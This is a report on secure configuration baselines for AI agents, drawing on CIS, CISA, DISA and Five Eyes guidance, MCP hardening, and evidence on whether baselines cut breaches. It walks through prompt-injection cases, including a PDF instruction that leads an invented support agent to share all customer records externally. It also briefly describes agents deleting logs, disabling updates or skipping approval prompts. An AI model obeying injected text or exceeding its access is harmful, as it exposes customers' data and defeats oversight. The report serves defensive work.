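# Secure configuration baselines for tool-using AI agents in organisations

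## What a configuration baseline is and what it can set for an AI agent

A secure configuration baseline is a written set of settings that an organisation requires on every system of a given kind, with a way to check each setting and a process for approving exceptions. Administrators have long used baselines for servers, laptops and network equipment. An AI agent is a newer kind of system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, taking some steps without a person's approval. Companies now connect agents to their email, files and customer records, and each connection has settings that somebody must choose or leave at their defaults.

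### One ordinary rule

CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, publishes a baseline for Microsoft Entra ID, the service that handles sign-in for organisations on Microsoft 365. Entra can allow employees to let a new app read their mailboxes without anyone else's approval. One of the baseline's rules, on "user consent to applications", removes or limits that ability.

The setting is a single field in the administrator's console, and CISA accepts two values for it. The stricter one prevents employees from consenting to any app. The looser one lets them consent only to apps from publishers that Microsoft has verified, and only for permissions that an administrator has classed as low-risk. CISA restricts consent because attackers trick people into granting malicious apps access to their data, and an app that has been granted access usually bypasses protections such as multi-factor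 sign-in. An administrator can check the value on the consent page and change it there if it isn't an accepted one. CISA's ScubaGear tool checks many of the agency's rules automatically.

An organisation can make an exception for a single app or drop the whole rule. Under a companion rule, an employee can request an exception for an app, and a reviewer looks at the app's permissions and approves or refuses. To drop the rule, the organisation can list it in ScubaGear's configuration file with a rationale and an optional expiry date. CISA wants that done only with approval from the organisation's risk management process. The tool's report still shows the rule, in grey and marked "Omitted".

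CISA wrote this rule for apps in general and last changed it in June 2023. But an agent that needs a Microsoft 365 mailbox will often get access through the same consent screen, so the rule already affects who may connect an agent.

Other publishers lay out their rules in much the same way. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) divides each of its recommendations into a description, a rationale, an impact, an audit and a remediation. The impact part records the rule's drawbacks. For example, CIS's rule for Windows 11 requires passwords of at least 14 characters, and under impact CIS warns that very long passwords can lower security because people write them down. Scarfone and Mell (2010) give another example in *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)*. Locking an account after one wrong password is the strongest defence against guessing, but it also locks out everyone who mistypes,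 and it lets an attacker lock out the whole staff by entering one wrong password for each account. A baseline therefore cannot simply list the strictest values.

*National Checklist Program for IT Products* (Quinn and Heiserman, 2026) treats "checklist", "hardening guide", "baseline" and "benchmark" as names for the same thing, and its list of products that such documents can cover now includes AI systems. In this report, a benchmark is a published baseline for a named product, which anyone can adopt or adapt. An organisation's own baseline is the version it has decided to require. Hardening is the work of changing settings to remove access and functions that a system does not need.

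### What a baseline is not

*Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011) defines a baseline configuration as a set of specifications that people have "formally reviewed and agreed on at a given point in time" and can change only through a change control procedure. A baseline gives an administrator specific values to set, whereas a policy states an aim, such as "no outside party gets company data without review", and a risk assessment estimates how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. Because changes to the baseline must go through change control, an administrator who loosens a setting without approval changes the running system but not the baseline. This departure from the approved baseline is called drift, and monitoring can find it so that somebody can reverse it.

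A misconfiguration also differs from a software flaw, which Scarfone and Mell define as an unintended error in design or code, such as failing to screen hostile input. The vendor has to repair a flaw. In a misconfiguration, the software works as designed, but a setting permits the harm. They add a third category, feature misuse, in which a useful feature depends on an assumption about trust that an attacker can violate. Their example is email software that displays web links on the assumption that nobody will send malicious ones.

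Agents do not fit this scheme well. Scarfone and Mell would count a switch as a security setting only if it alters security alone, and would class a switch that turns off a whole feature under misuse. Almost every setting that matters on an agent is of the second kind, since removing its ability to send email changes what it can do as well as how safe it is. In practice a baseline has to cover both kinds, and "misconfiguration" is best read broadly, as any setting that permits harm even though the software works as designed.

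### From a request to an action

A language model on its own produces text. Without tools, as Granados (2026) describes it, the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one. An agent closes that gap in a loop:

1. A person types a request, or an event such as a new support ticket starts one.
2. The agent client, which is the program around the model, assembles the text that the model will read. This includes the system prompt (the organisation's standing instructions), the request, and a description of each tool on offer.
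3. The model produces either an answer or a tool call. A tool call is a short structured message that names a tool, such as "look up customer", and fills in the details, such as a customer number.
4. The client compares the call with its permission settings. It refuses, or stops to ask a person, or goes ahead at once because someone has preapproved that class of action.
5. The client sends the call through a connector, a configured link to an outside service, with its own credentials. Each credential has a scope: the named set of operations and data that it allows. The service should refuse anything outside it.
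6. The result comes back as text. The client adds it to what the model has already read, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer.

Many connectors link an agent to an MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate programs. Anthropic introduced it in 2024. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, illustrate it with a flight booking. The client requests a list of tools from the airline's server, calls the one for searching flights, and passes the results back to the model, which writes a reply. They also point out that the June 2025 revision of the protocol specified how messages travel but did not enforce any access control. The Model Context Protocol project lists "authorization hardening" among the changes in its July 2026 revision. Even with a better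 protocol, each organisation still has to decide how much a given credential should give access to.

Step 6 is the weak point because whatever a tool returns enters the same stream of text as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material the agent will read, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. Errico and colleagues imagine a customer who writes in a support ticket that, to debug the problem, the agent must gather all the logs it can reach, compress them and upload them to a certain address. A model may well ignore such a line, but a baseline has to account for cases where the model follows it.

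### The confused deputy

The customer in that example has no account on the company's data systems, but the agent does, and the customer gets the agent to use it. Security engineers called this the confused deputy problem long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Any customer could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing file. A customer who had learned the billing file's name ran the compiler and gave that name as the destination for optional debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to the file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions instead, so the output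 overwrote the billing records.

According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which authority it was using for which job. Hardy says the code was correct when written and "became wrong" on the day somebody widened the compiler's permissions, which was a configuration change.

Hardy favours giving a program each specific authority along with the task that needs it, so that a customer's output can go only where that customer may write. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is to handle each person's request with that person's own access rather than with one powerful account. This matters more for agents than it did for the compiler, because the compiler took a file name in one known place, whereas an agent can pick up an instruction from anything it reads. The Australian Signals Directorate's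 guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from four allied countries, applies the term "confused deputy" to a procurement agent whose access to financial systems an attacker exploits.

### Where the settings are

An agent's settings are spread over several systems. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) describes agents as extending across identity, the machines they run on, stores of knowledge, integrations and monitoring. In many organisations, a different team manages each of these. Dividing the settings into six layers is enough for writing a baseline.

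| Layer | What a baseline can set there | What applies the setting |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions on tasks, limits and things to refuse | The model, if it follows them |
| Agent client | Which tools the model can call; which calls run without asking | The client's code |
| Connectors | Which servers the agent may use, in which versions, with which tools | The client, or a gateway in front of the servers |
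| Identity and credentials | Whose account the agent uses; scopes; expiry dates | The service that receives the call |
| Host and network | Which files and programs the agent can reach; which outside addresses | The operating system and firewall |
| Provider's administration console | Which features and connectors staff can switch on; sharing; log retention | The provider's servers |

Allow lists and pinning appear in several of these rows. An allow list specifies what the organisation permits, and everything else is blocked. Pinning fixes a component to an exact version, so that a new release cannot be adopted without review.

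Unlike the other settings in a baseline, the system prompt has nothing to enforce it except the model's own output. The model processes an instruction such as "never share customer data" as text alongside the rest of its input, which may include a hostile attachment. The instruction may make a leak less likely, but an auditor cannot rely on it as a check, because confirming that it is present shows little about whether the model will follow it.

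Ordinary code applies the settings of the client and the connectors, but the model's output can still affect what those settings allow. The model fills in the details of each call, so a loose preapproval ("any database query") covers whatever query the model writes. The model often also writes the explanation that a person reads before clicking "approve". If the agent can edit files in the folder where the client keeps its settings, a tool call can change those settings.

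Enforcement in the last three rows happens outside the model, so a database that rejects a credential will reject it however persuasive the text that led to the request. This holds only if the agent's own account has no administrative rights over those layers and the service checks the permission on every call. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check it once, at start-up, and then keep acting on a stale "allow".

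### A support agent and its default settings

Take a mid-sized company that puts an agent on its support desk. The company is invented, and its settings are plausible defaults, not those of any one product. The agent reads tickets and their attachments, queries the customer database, drafts email replies and can share documents, such as manuals, with customers. On the first day its configuration looks like this:

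- The system prompt tells it to help customers and to keep other customers' details private.
- The client preapproves reading tickets and attachments, querying the database, and creating and sharing documents. Sending an email takes a click from a support worker.
- Each connector exposes every tool that its server offers, and the client loads the newest version of each server when it starts.
- One service account handles all requests. It can read every customer record, and its credentials never expire.
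- The document store lets that account share files with any outside address.
- The host machine can open connections to any address on the internet.
- Staff can add connectors without review.
- The log keeps conversations for 30 days and leaves out the details of tool calls.

Suppose a stranger opens a ticket about a faulty invoice and attaches a PDF. Small print in the PDF contains an instruction to collect the names, addresses and order histories of all business customers into a document "for reconciliation" and share it with an address the stranger controls. If the model follows it, the database query runs because the client preapproves queries and the account can read every record. The model then creates the document in the store and can share it because the client preapproves sharing and the store accepts outside addresses. The support worker sees a draft reply about the invoice and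 sends it. The log records the conversation about the invoice, but not the query or the address the document was shared with.

This happened without any software flaw. The company's one careful default required a click before an email went out. That guarded one egress path (a way for data or actions to leave the organisation's systems), but document sharing and the open network connection were unguarded. Errico and colleagues describe the general pattern as three systems in a row: one that supplies the instruction, one that holds the data, and one that carries the data out. They call an agent that has all three a "lethal trifecta", a term they take from the programmer Simon Willison.

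The same description suggests what access a baseline can restrict. If the database credential covers only the customer whose ticket is open, the stranger's PDF can expose little beyond the stranger's own record. This restriction applies least privilege, the rule that a user, program or agent gets only the access its task needs. If the store also blocks outside sharing, the document can't leave by that route, though it may still leave through the host's open network connection. The first restriction prevents support workers from asking the agent whether other customers have reported the same fault, and the second means somebody has to send the manuals by hand.

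Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each setting prevents, and the evidence on that is uneven. Expert guidance covers nearly every setting, but it records judgement. Insurance claims and field studies cover real losses, mostly on older kinds of system, but firms that harden their systems tend to be careful in other ways too, so it is hard to tell whether the settings reduced their losses. Breach records contain only what somebody discovered and reported. Of these sources, only controlled tests can change one setting on an agent and hold the rest constant, but they use attacks and tasks that researchers made up. A scan of deployed configurations can show that a risky default is common, but not that it harmed anyone. A single case report proves that something can happen, and a survey records what people believe about their own systems.

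## Baselines written by expert agreement, from operating systems to agents

Specialists have been agreeing on secure settings for operating systems for more than 25 years. They have had time to learn which rules break software, and they have turned many of the rules into checks that a program can run. The main guides for agents date from spring 2026, and most of their advice is more general than a specific setting. An organisation that adopts one still has to work out which settings to change, what values to give them, and how to check them.

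### Military guides and a federal mandate

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs networks for the US military, has published Security Technical Implementation Guides, or STIGs, since 1998. Each STIG covers one product and gives a check and a fix for every rule. DISA grades the rules by severity, from Category I for weaknesses that lead directly to a loss of data or control, to Category III for those that only weaken other protections. STIG Viewer's online catalogue *NIST 800-171 v2* lists 262 rules for Windows 11 and 160 for macOS 26.

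A vendor can draft the STIG for its own product, which it knows well, but DISA, a customer with a lot to lose, decides whether the draft is good enough. According to MITRE's *Vendor STIG Process Guide*, the vendor sends DISA a work in progress within 60 days of DISA's decision to proceed, and a complete first draft within 90. DISA then accepts the draft, allows more time, asks for revisions or rejects it.

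Associations of auditors and security professionals helped found CIS in 2000 as a nonprofit that would publish settings for any organisation, and volunteers from companies and governments worked out those settings by consensus. In 2002 CIS, DISA, the National Security Agency and several others agreed on common settings for Windows 2000. That year Congress also passed the Cyber Security Research and Development Act, which required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop checklists for software in wide federal use. NIST's checklist programme is mainly a catalogue of checklists submitted by vendors, agencies and groups such as CIS. NIST screens each checklist, invites public comment and requires its authors to keep it current.

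US civilian agencies largely chose their own Windows settings until March 2007, when the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-07-11. It gave them until 1 February 2008 to put common settings on every computer running Windows XP or Vista. These settings, called the Federal Desktop Core Configuration, were based on a standard setup that the Air Force had developed with Microsoft. Under purchasing rules in a second memorandum, issued in June 2007, suppliers had to certify that their software worked on the standard configuration, and programs for ordinary users had to run without administrator rights.

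The purchasing rule was probably the most useful part. A single agency can't do much about a supplier whose program requires administrator rights, but the whole federal government can. Compliance with the settings themselves was less consistent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in March 2010 that none of the 24 major agencies had applied every required setting to every relevant computer. Agencies struggled to adapt older applications, to judge the risk of their exceptions, and to monitor computers afterwards. The auditors counted settings, so their report doesn't show whether agencies suffered fewer break-ins.

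One of the required settings, FIPS mode, restricts Windows programs to cryptographic code that has passed a government validation programme. For years, it caused many programs built on Microsoft's .NET framework to stop with an error, because they called newer code that was just as strong but that nobody had put through validation. In 2014 Aaron Margosis of Microsoft announced that the company would no longer recommend the setting in its own baselines.

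Administrators can rarely tell in advance which of several hundred rules will do this. *Better Safe Than Sorry!* (Stöckle, Sammereier and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that applies different combinations of rules to test machines, checks whether the software still works, and uses machine learning to identify the rules behind the failures. When tested on problems that administrators at Siemens had described, it found the rules responsible. The same approach should work for agents, provided that somebody first writes down the tasks that the hardened agent must still complete.

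The federal mandate also created a reporting problem, since no agency could inspect every desktop by hand. NIST responded with the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP), a family of standard formats for writing rules that any compatible scanner can test. One file lists the rules with their wording and severity, and another specifies where on the machine to look and what value to expect. For the 14-character password rule, the scanner reads the minimum length set on the system and compares it with 14. This works well when a setting has a value in a known place, but much of the guidance for agents consists of rules such as "review each agent's permissions regularly", which have no such value to check.

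### How a benchmark rule is made and unmade

CIS still relies on volunteers to write its benchmarks. They propose rules, test them and file tickets against the ones that cause problems. In its June 2026 update, CIS (2026) thanks a "community consensus group" for the biweekly reviews that guided changes to its Microsoft 365 benchmark. Product makers also take part. CIS (2025) notes that Cockroach Labs and OceanBase created the benchmarks for their own databases, and that IBM staff led the editing of the IBM Cloud benchmark.

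CIS gives each rule a level. According to OneAdvanced's *What's new in the CIS Microsoft 365 Benchmark v6.0.1*, Level 1 rules suit most organisations, and Level 2 rules may impair functionality. CIS also marks whether a tool can check the rule or a person has to. Older benchmarks instead labelled rules "scored" or "not scored", and only scored rules counted towards an organisation's result.

Revisions can change many of a benchmark's rules. Version 2.0.0 of the benchmark for Ubuntu Linux 24.04 added 122 rules, dropped 101 and updated 129. The Windows Server 2019 benchmark gained 2 settings and lost 14, while the Microsoft 365 benchmark gained 22 new rules and another 12 from a related benchmark, and lost 2. Products change and settings disappear, so a dropped rule wasn't necessarily a bad one. But an organisation that adopted a benchmark two years ago and hasn't checked for updates since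 may be enforcing rules that the benchmark no longer includes.

The CIS benchmark for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, already has a rule that applies directly to agent connectors. Agents in VS Code, such as GitHub Copilot, can call tools through MCP. Tenable, which makes scanning software, publishes the rule as *1.1.1 (L2) Ensure 'ChatMCP' is set to 'Disabled'*. The stated reason is that connecting to another party's MCP server may disclose information to whoever runs it. An administrator applies the rule through Group Policy, the Windows system for managing many computers at once, and a scanner can check the value. The stated impact is that users will not be able to use MCP servers.

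This is a proper benchmark rule, with a value, a reason, a fix and a stated drawback. It is also very blunt, since it treats an organisation's internal servers the same as outside ones, which may be why CIS put it at Level 2. The audit file in Tenable's *CIS Visual Studio Code GPO v1.0.0 L2* (2025) is dated 14 November 2025. Four days later, GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) announced the main alternative to switching MCP off altogether, a finer control that lets administrators publish a catalogue of approved servers and block the rest. CIS's product page, *Visual Studio*, still offers version 1.0.0.

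### The Five Eyes guide

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026). The document sorts the dangers of agents into five classes.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs, as when a calendar bot can read everyone's meetings. Design and configuration risks come from how people assemble the system, for instance when they add an outside component without reviewing its permissions. Behaviour risks cover actions nobody intended. For example, an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks arise from the links between agents and tools, as when one agent makes something up and others accept it as true. Accountability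 risks appear after something has gone wrong, for instance when several agents handled a payment and nobody can tell from the logs which one caused the error.

The classes overlap despite their separate headings. Under behaviour, the agencies describe an insider who asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has write access across the whole file system. This is at least as much a privilege problem as a behaviour problem, because an account without write access to the logs could not have deleted them, however the model interpreted the request.

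The guide contains more than 100 recommended practices. The ones that come closest to settings are these:

- Give each agent a distinct identity, with its own keys or certificates.
- Keep a registry of approved agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that is not in it.
- Restrict tools to an allow list that names versions as well as tools, and verify those versions regularly.
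- Set agents to stop and pass the matter to a person when a situation is uncertain.
- Prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. An agent may delegate without approval only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what.
- Require a person's approval before actions such as resetting a system, sending data out over the network or deleting critical records. The designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and the agent never does.
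- Keep agents in environments from which they cannot write to the logs.

Even these leave open how often "periodically" is and how to determine what counts as "uncertain". Other practices are further from anything an administrator could set today. The agencies want trust scores that fall when an agent behaves oddly, and mechanisms that flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. They also recommend interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to show the reasoning behind its decisions, but an ordinary company's IT department would not know how to start using them.

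The agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably, and that many governance arrangements made for people don't transfer well to agents.

### The CIS companion guides

Eleven days earlier, CIS (2026) had published three "companion guides" written with Astrix Security and Cequence Security, which sell products for controlling what agents can reach. One guide covers language models, one agents and one MCP. All three apply the CIS Controls, the organisation's general list of defensive measures. According to the *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide*, the Controls date from before generative AI became a business platform.

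A rule in the CIS Benchmarks specifies a setting and its value, whereas the CIS Controls consist of "safeguards". A typical safeguard in CIS's published list requires a weekly process for dealing with unauthorised assets. An auditor can ask for proof that somebody did this, but can't check it by reading a setting. CIS built the guides on the Controls, which spared security teams a new framework but also means that the guides specify safeguards rather than settings.

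CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* recommends strict allow lists for tools, limits on privileges, identity and access controls on every tool call, mandatory human approval for high-impact actions and a full trace of the agent's actions. CIS also gives more attention than the agencies do to memory, the notes and documents that an agent stores and retrieves later. An attacker who plants something in memory can change how the agent behaves from then on, so CIS recommends access controls, deletion rules and validation of stored content before the agent uses it.

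CIS's MCP guide, *Securing the Integration Protocol*, comes closest to a technical baseline. Its first principle is that a request from the model is never an authorisation decision. The server, or a gateway in front of it, must check who is calling, whether the credential is valid and what it permits. The guide warns against "token passthrough", in which a server forwards a credential meant for one service to another, and against treating a session identifier as proof of identity.

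CIS is strongest on what happens after a server is approved. An MCP server can change the tools it offers, so one that was harmless when reviewed may later expose a dangerous function, through an ordinary update or because its owner planned it. CIS requires organisations to keep a list of approved servers, use signed software, record a baseline of each server's capabilities and refuse anything new by default. The support desk in the previous section would fail these requirements because its client loads the newest version of every server at start-up.

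On 27 July 2026, CIS (2026) added a spreadsheet workbook that organisations can use to map AI safeguards to their systems and track who is responsible for each safeguard and how far along it is. Its three domains are asset visibility and governance, secure software and supply chains, and data protection.

The two vendors have an obvious interest in what the guide requires. In *CIS MCP Security Guide*, Dasher (2026), Cequence's vice president of marketing, matches the MCP guide's requirements to features of the Cequence AI Gateway. He writes that the guide defines what enterprises should do and that the gateway "operationalizes it". CIS credits Astrix, whose business is securing the accounts and credentials that software uses, with ensuring a "strong emphasis on identity". Companies that sell gateways will tend to see problems that a gateway solves, though this doesn't make the requirements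 wrong. A small firm might gain as much security by connecting its agent to fewer things.

### Overlays and benchmarks still to come

NIST has been working on control overlays for AI systems, which could fill part of the gap. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls, made by tailoring a general baseline to one kind of system. The controls come from Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue that US federal agencies use. An overlay for agents would specify which of those controls apply to a system that calls tools, and what they mean for it.

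No such overlay exists yet. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 that proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists both agent overlays as proposed use cases. The project's new name follows a September 2026 executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

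CIS does not appear to have published a benchmark for any agent product either. It has more than 100 benchmarks, and its November 2026 update, summarised in CIS's *All Insights*, names Microsoft, AWS, Kubernetes, Docker and NGINX. The VS Code rule is the closest equivalent. There is a precedent for product benchmarks following later, though. Security Informed's *CIS* reports that when CIS issued general guidance on software supply chains, it planned to expand that guidance into benchmarks for particular platforms.

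In the meantime, vendors are supplying the settings. Since June 2026, administrators can stop Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code from skipping permission prompts automatically, a mode that users call "yolo". GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) gives the field, `disableBypassPermissionsMode`, and the value, `"disable"`. According to Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies*, a value that an organisation sets by policy overrides whatever the user or project has chosen. Microsoft also publishes configuration steps for agents built in its Copilot Studio, each with an estimate of the effort involved. These settings and steps could form the basis of a benchmark, but no outside group decides which values to require, and a vendor may be slow to recommend turning off its own features.

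### What the guides have in common

The table compares the agencies' guide with CIS's summaries of its agent and MCP guides. NIST has no column because it has no agent requirements.

| Requirement | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | CIS | How an organisation could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow list for tools | Yes, with versions | Yes, for tools and servers | Read the list, then try a tool that is not on it |
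| Permission check on every call, outside the model | Yes, at a central decision point | Yes, at the server or gateway | Revoke a credential mid-session and try again |
| Least privilege | Yes | Yes | Listing the scopes is easy; deciding which ones the task needs is a judgement |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | Yes | Yes | Easy once somebody has listed the actions |
| Record of the agent's actions | Yes | Yes | Run a known task and look for it in the log |
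| Own identity and keys for each agent | Yes | Identity controls on each call | Look for accounts that several agents share |
| Registry that shuts out unlisted agents | Yes | Registry of servers | Compare the registry with active accounts |
| No agent changes its own privileges | Yes | Not in the summaries | Attempt the change from the agent's account |
| Refusal of newly added tools by default | Not in these words; versions need regular checks | Yes | Add a tool to a test server |
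| Stopping when uncertain | Yes | Not in the summaries | Hard, because it depends on the model's judgement |
| Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Yes | No | Impossible until somebody defines both terms |

The first five requirements appear on both sides, and an administrator could test most of them in an afternoon. The terms "least" and "high-impact" are the difficult part. A scanner can report that a support agent's account can read every customer record, but someone who knows the work has to decide whether it should have that access.

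Microsoft's self-assessment, *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance*, shows how easily a safeguard can appear to be met. Microsoft compares its agent governance toolkit with the CIS safeguards it considers relevant, and states that the result is not a certification. The summary counts 42 safeguards, 28 of them "fully addressed", but the table below it rates 52, with 35 marked "full". Some of the matches are also generous. A safeguard on encrypting data on users' devices is rated as fully met because the toolkit encrypts messages between agents, which would not protect a file on a stolen laptop. A rule that names a specific setting and its required value leaves much less room for generous matching.

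The guides also differ over what should check an agent's proposed action. The agencies' suggestions include a second agent that validates new tasks against policy, and approval by several agents for actions of moderate risk. CIS encourages guardrails that evaluate every action deterministically, so that the same request always gets the same answer, and it lists blind trust in another agent's output as a danger. CIS has the stronger case where a fixed rule can express the limit, because a second model may read the same hostile document as the first and follow the same instruction. A second model is more useful for questions that no fixed rule can capture, such as whether a reply to a customer reveals confidential information.

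### Low-risk tasks only

The sources disagree most about what agents should be used for. The agencies say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should consider alternatives, including dropping a low-value process. CIS assumes that companies are already using AI for work that involves sensitive data. In explaining why it wrote the guides, it describes AI as "no longer experimental" and in need of the same rigour as other business systems. Dasher goes further, writing that companies with a proper foundation can deploy agents "rapidly and safely".

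The support desk's customer names, addresses and order histories are sensitive on any ordinary reading, so the agencies' sentence would rule out the agent or limit it to answering questions from the public manuals. Under CIS's approach, the company could keep the agent and restrict what it can access.

The agencies don't hold to their limit consistently. In the same guide, they recommend short-lived credentials for high-impact actions and a combination of human and multi-agent approval for high-stakes ones, and neither would be much use to an organisation that kept agents to trivial work. CISA omits the limit from the list of recommendations in its announcement and instead warns against "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data, which suggests that narrow access might be acceptable. The limit is probably meant as a starting point, because the agencies advise organisations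 to begin with low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access as they evaluate it, and they tie their caution to standards and tests that are still immature.

Their position follows from their premises. If nobody can reliably validate an agent's security, it makes sense to control how much damage the agent could do. CIS starts instead from the fact that agents are already in use, and advice to avoid sensitive data is of little help to a security team whose colleagues have already connected the customer database. Neither side offers figures on how often agents cause harm with sensitive data, so the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof.

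### How much expert agreement proves

The agencies illustrate their risk classes with invented scenarios and refer readers to other frameworks and lists of threats. They cite no incident counts or losses, and they don't compare organisations that followed such advice with those that didn't. CIS calls the risks "already material" and lists several, but gives no cases or numbers. In the press release for the guides, Cequence's chief technology officer says that they codify what the company has learned from deploying agents at very large enterprises. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. CIS publishes percentages for its Controls in general, which are based on experts matching safeguards to known attack techniques.

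The agencies and CIS's partners arrived at many of the same requirements, which is some evidence in favour of those requirements because the agencies do not sell gateways. The evidence would be stronger if the two groups had worked from separate evidence, since specialists with the same training are likely to agree about a new technology whether or not they are right. Both groups started from principles the profession has shared for decades, such as least privilege, and the agencies' reading list includes the industry's lists of threats.

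The missing data matters more for some rules than for others. It is clear without a field study that limiting the support agent's database credential to the current customer protects other customers' records. The open questions are how often such attacks happen and how much work the restriction prevents. Rules that rely on how a person or a model will respond are much less certain, and the profession's record with them is poor. For decades, baselines required staff to change their passwords every few months, on the plausible theory that a stolen password would soon expire. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this in 2010 on old accounts at the University of North Carolina. They found that someone who knew a user's previous password could often work out the next one, because people made small, predictable changes. Microsoft kept the rule in its Windows baseline until 2019.

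Human approval could turn out the same way. Both guides require it for high-impact actions, but it protects nothing unless the person reads the request before approving it. GitHub had to give administrators a way to turn off "yolo mode", which lets users skip the approval prompts.

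## Whether baselines reduce breaches: insurance claims, field studies and technique mappings

Firms that use tools to keep their security settings in place make fewer cyber insurance claims than firms that don't. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, found a more than fivefold difference. It is unclear how much of that difference the settings caused, because firms that use these tools may also be more careful in other ways. The claims also date from 2020 and 2021, before companies gave AI agents access to their systems. Other researchers have avoided the problem of comparing careful firms with careless ones, but only by estimating what a control should stop rather than measuring its effect.

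### Matching safeguards to attack techniques

The percentages CIS publishes for its Controls come from its Community Defense Model. CIS built the model on ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, such as guessing passwords or disabling antivirus software. CIS used industry reports to pick five common types of attack: malware, ransomware, web application hacking, misuse of access by insiders, and targeted intrusion. It listed the techniques used in each type and worked out which of its safeguards defend against them.

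In version 2.0, CIS says its basic safeguards, the cheapest and easiest group, defend against 77% of the techniques in the five attack types, and the full set defends against 91%. Safeguard 4.1, which requires a process for establishing and maintaining secure configurations, ranks highest. CIS (2021) calls it a "linchpin" for all five types.

The 77% is the share of listed techniques that the safeguards cover, not the share of attacks they would stop. Rare techniques count as much as common ones, and a technique counts as covered even if a safeguard only detects it. The figure also assumes that the organisation has implemented each safeguard properly. If attackers have three ways into a network and the safeguards block two, coverage is 67%, but the attackers can still use the third. Coverage is only 33% when the safeguards block one step of an attack that needs three in a row, yet that attack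 fails. The percentage can therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of protection, and the mapping doesn't show which.

The figures also change when CIS changes its method, even if organisations' systems are no less safe. The basic safeguards covered 100% of the insider techniques in version 1.0 but 86% in version 2.0, after CIS had mapped in finer detail and adopted newer editions of both ATT&CK and its own Controls.

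CIS has mapped some of its benchmarks in the same way. According to Help Net Security's *Cyber-attack defense*, 74% of the recommendations in a CIS benchmark for Windows 10 map to a ransomware technique, and 41% map to a technique for hacking web applications. These are percentages of recommendations, whereas the 77% was a percentage of techniques, so they don't measure how many techniques the benchmark covers.

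Mapping is still an easy way to find gaps. A list of every route by which customer data might leave the support desk, with the matching safeguard beside each, would have shown that document sharing had no safeguard. CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026) describes a version 3.0 of the model that adds the stage of an attack at which each safeguard acts. That should help with multi-step attacks, although the model will still be an analysis of what safeguards ought to do.

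### Sampled flaws and reconstructed breaches

Cyber Essentials, a UK government certification scheme, requires five kinds of control: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and prompt patching. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, examined how many known software vulnerabilities those controls would deal with, using a random sample of 200 from the 10,488 that a public database had recorded over two years. The researchers then interviewed staff and reviewed networks and configurations at four small businesses: a finance firm, a scientific specialist, a web developer and a hotel.

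Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one of the four businesses. Two researchers independently judged how well the controls, if in place, would mitigate each of the 137. They concluded that the controls would fully mitigate 95 and partly mitigate 40, or 98.5% in total, and would have no effect on the other two.

The 98.5% includes 40 vulnerabilities that were only partly mitigated. For 38 of them, the business would have to wait for a vendor to release a patch. The researchers also assumed that businesses install patches promptly and follow the scheme almost perfectly, and they left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks. They acknowledge these limits, but the UK technology ministry's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (DSIT, 2024) omits them when it cites the original 2015 version of the research for controls that "stop up to 99%" of vulnerabilities originating on the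 internet.

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, object to the random sample of vulnerabilities. Attackers choose the vulnerabilities that give them the most for the least effort, and only about 5% are ever exploited. A control could address nearly all of a random sample and still miss the few that attackers exploit. They also call the four businesses hypothetical, which is a little unfair because the businesses were real and only their use of the controls was hypothetical.

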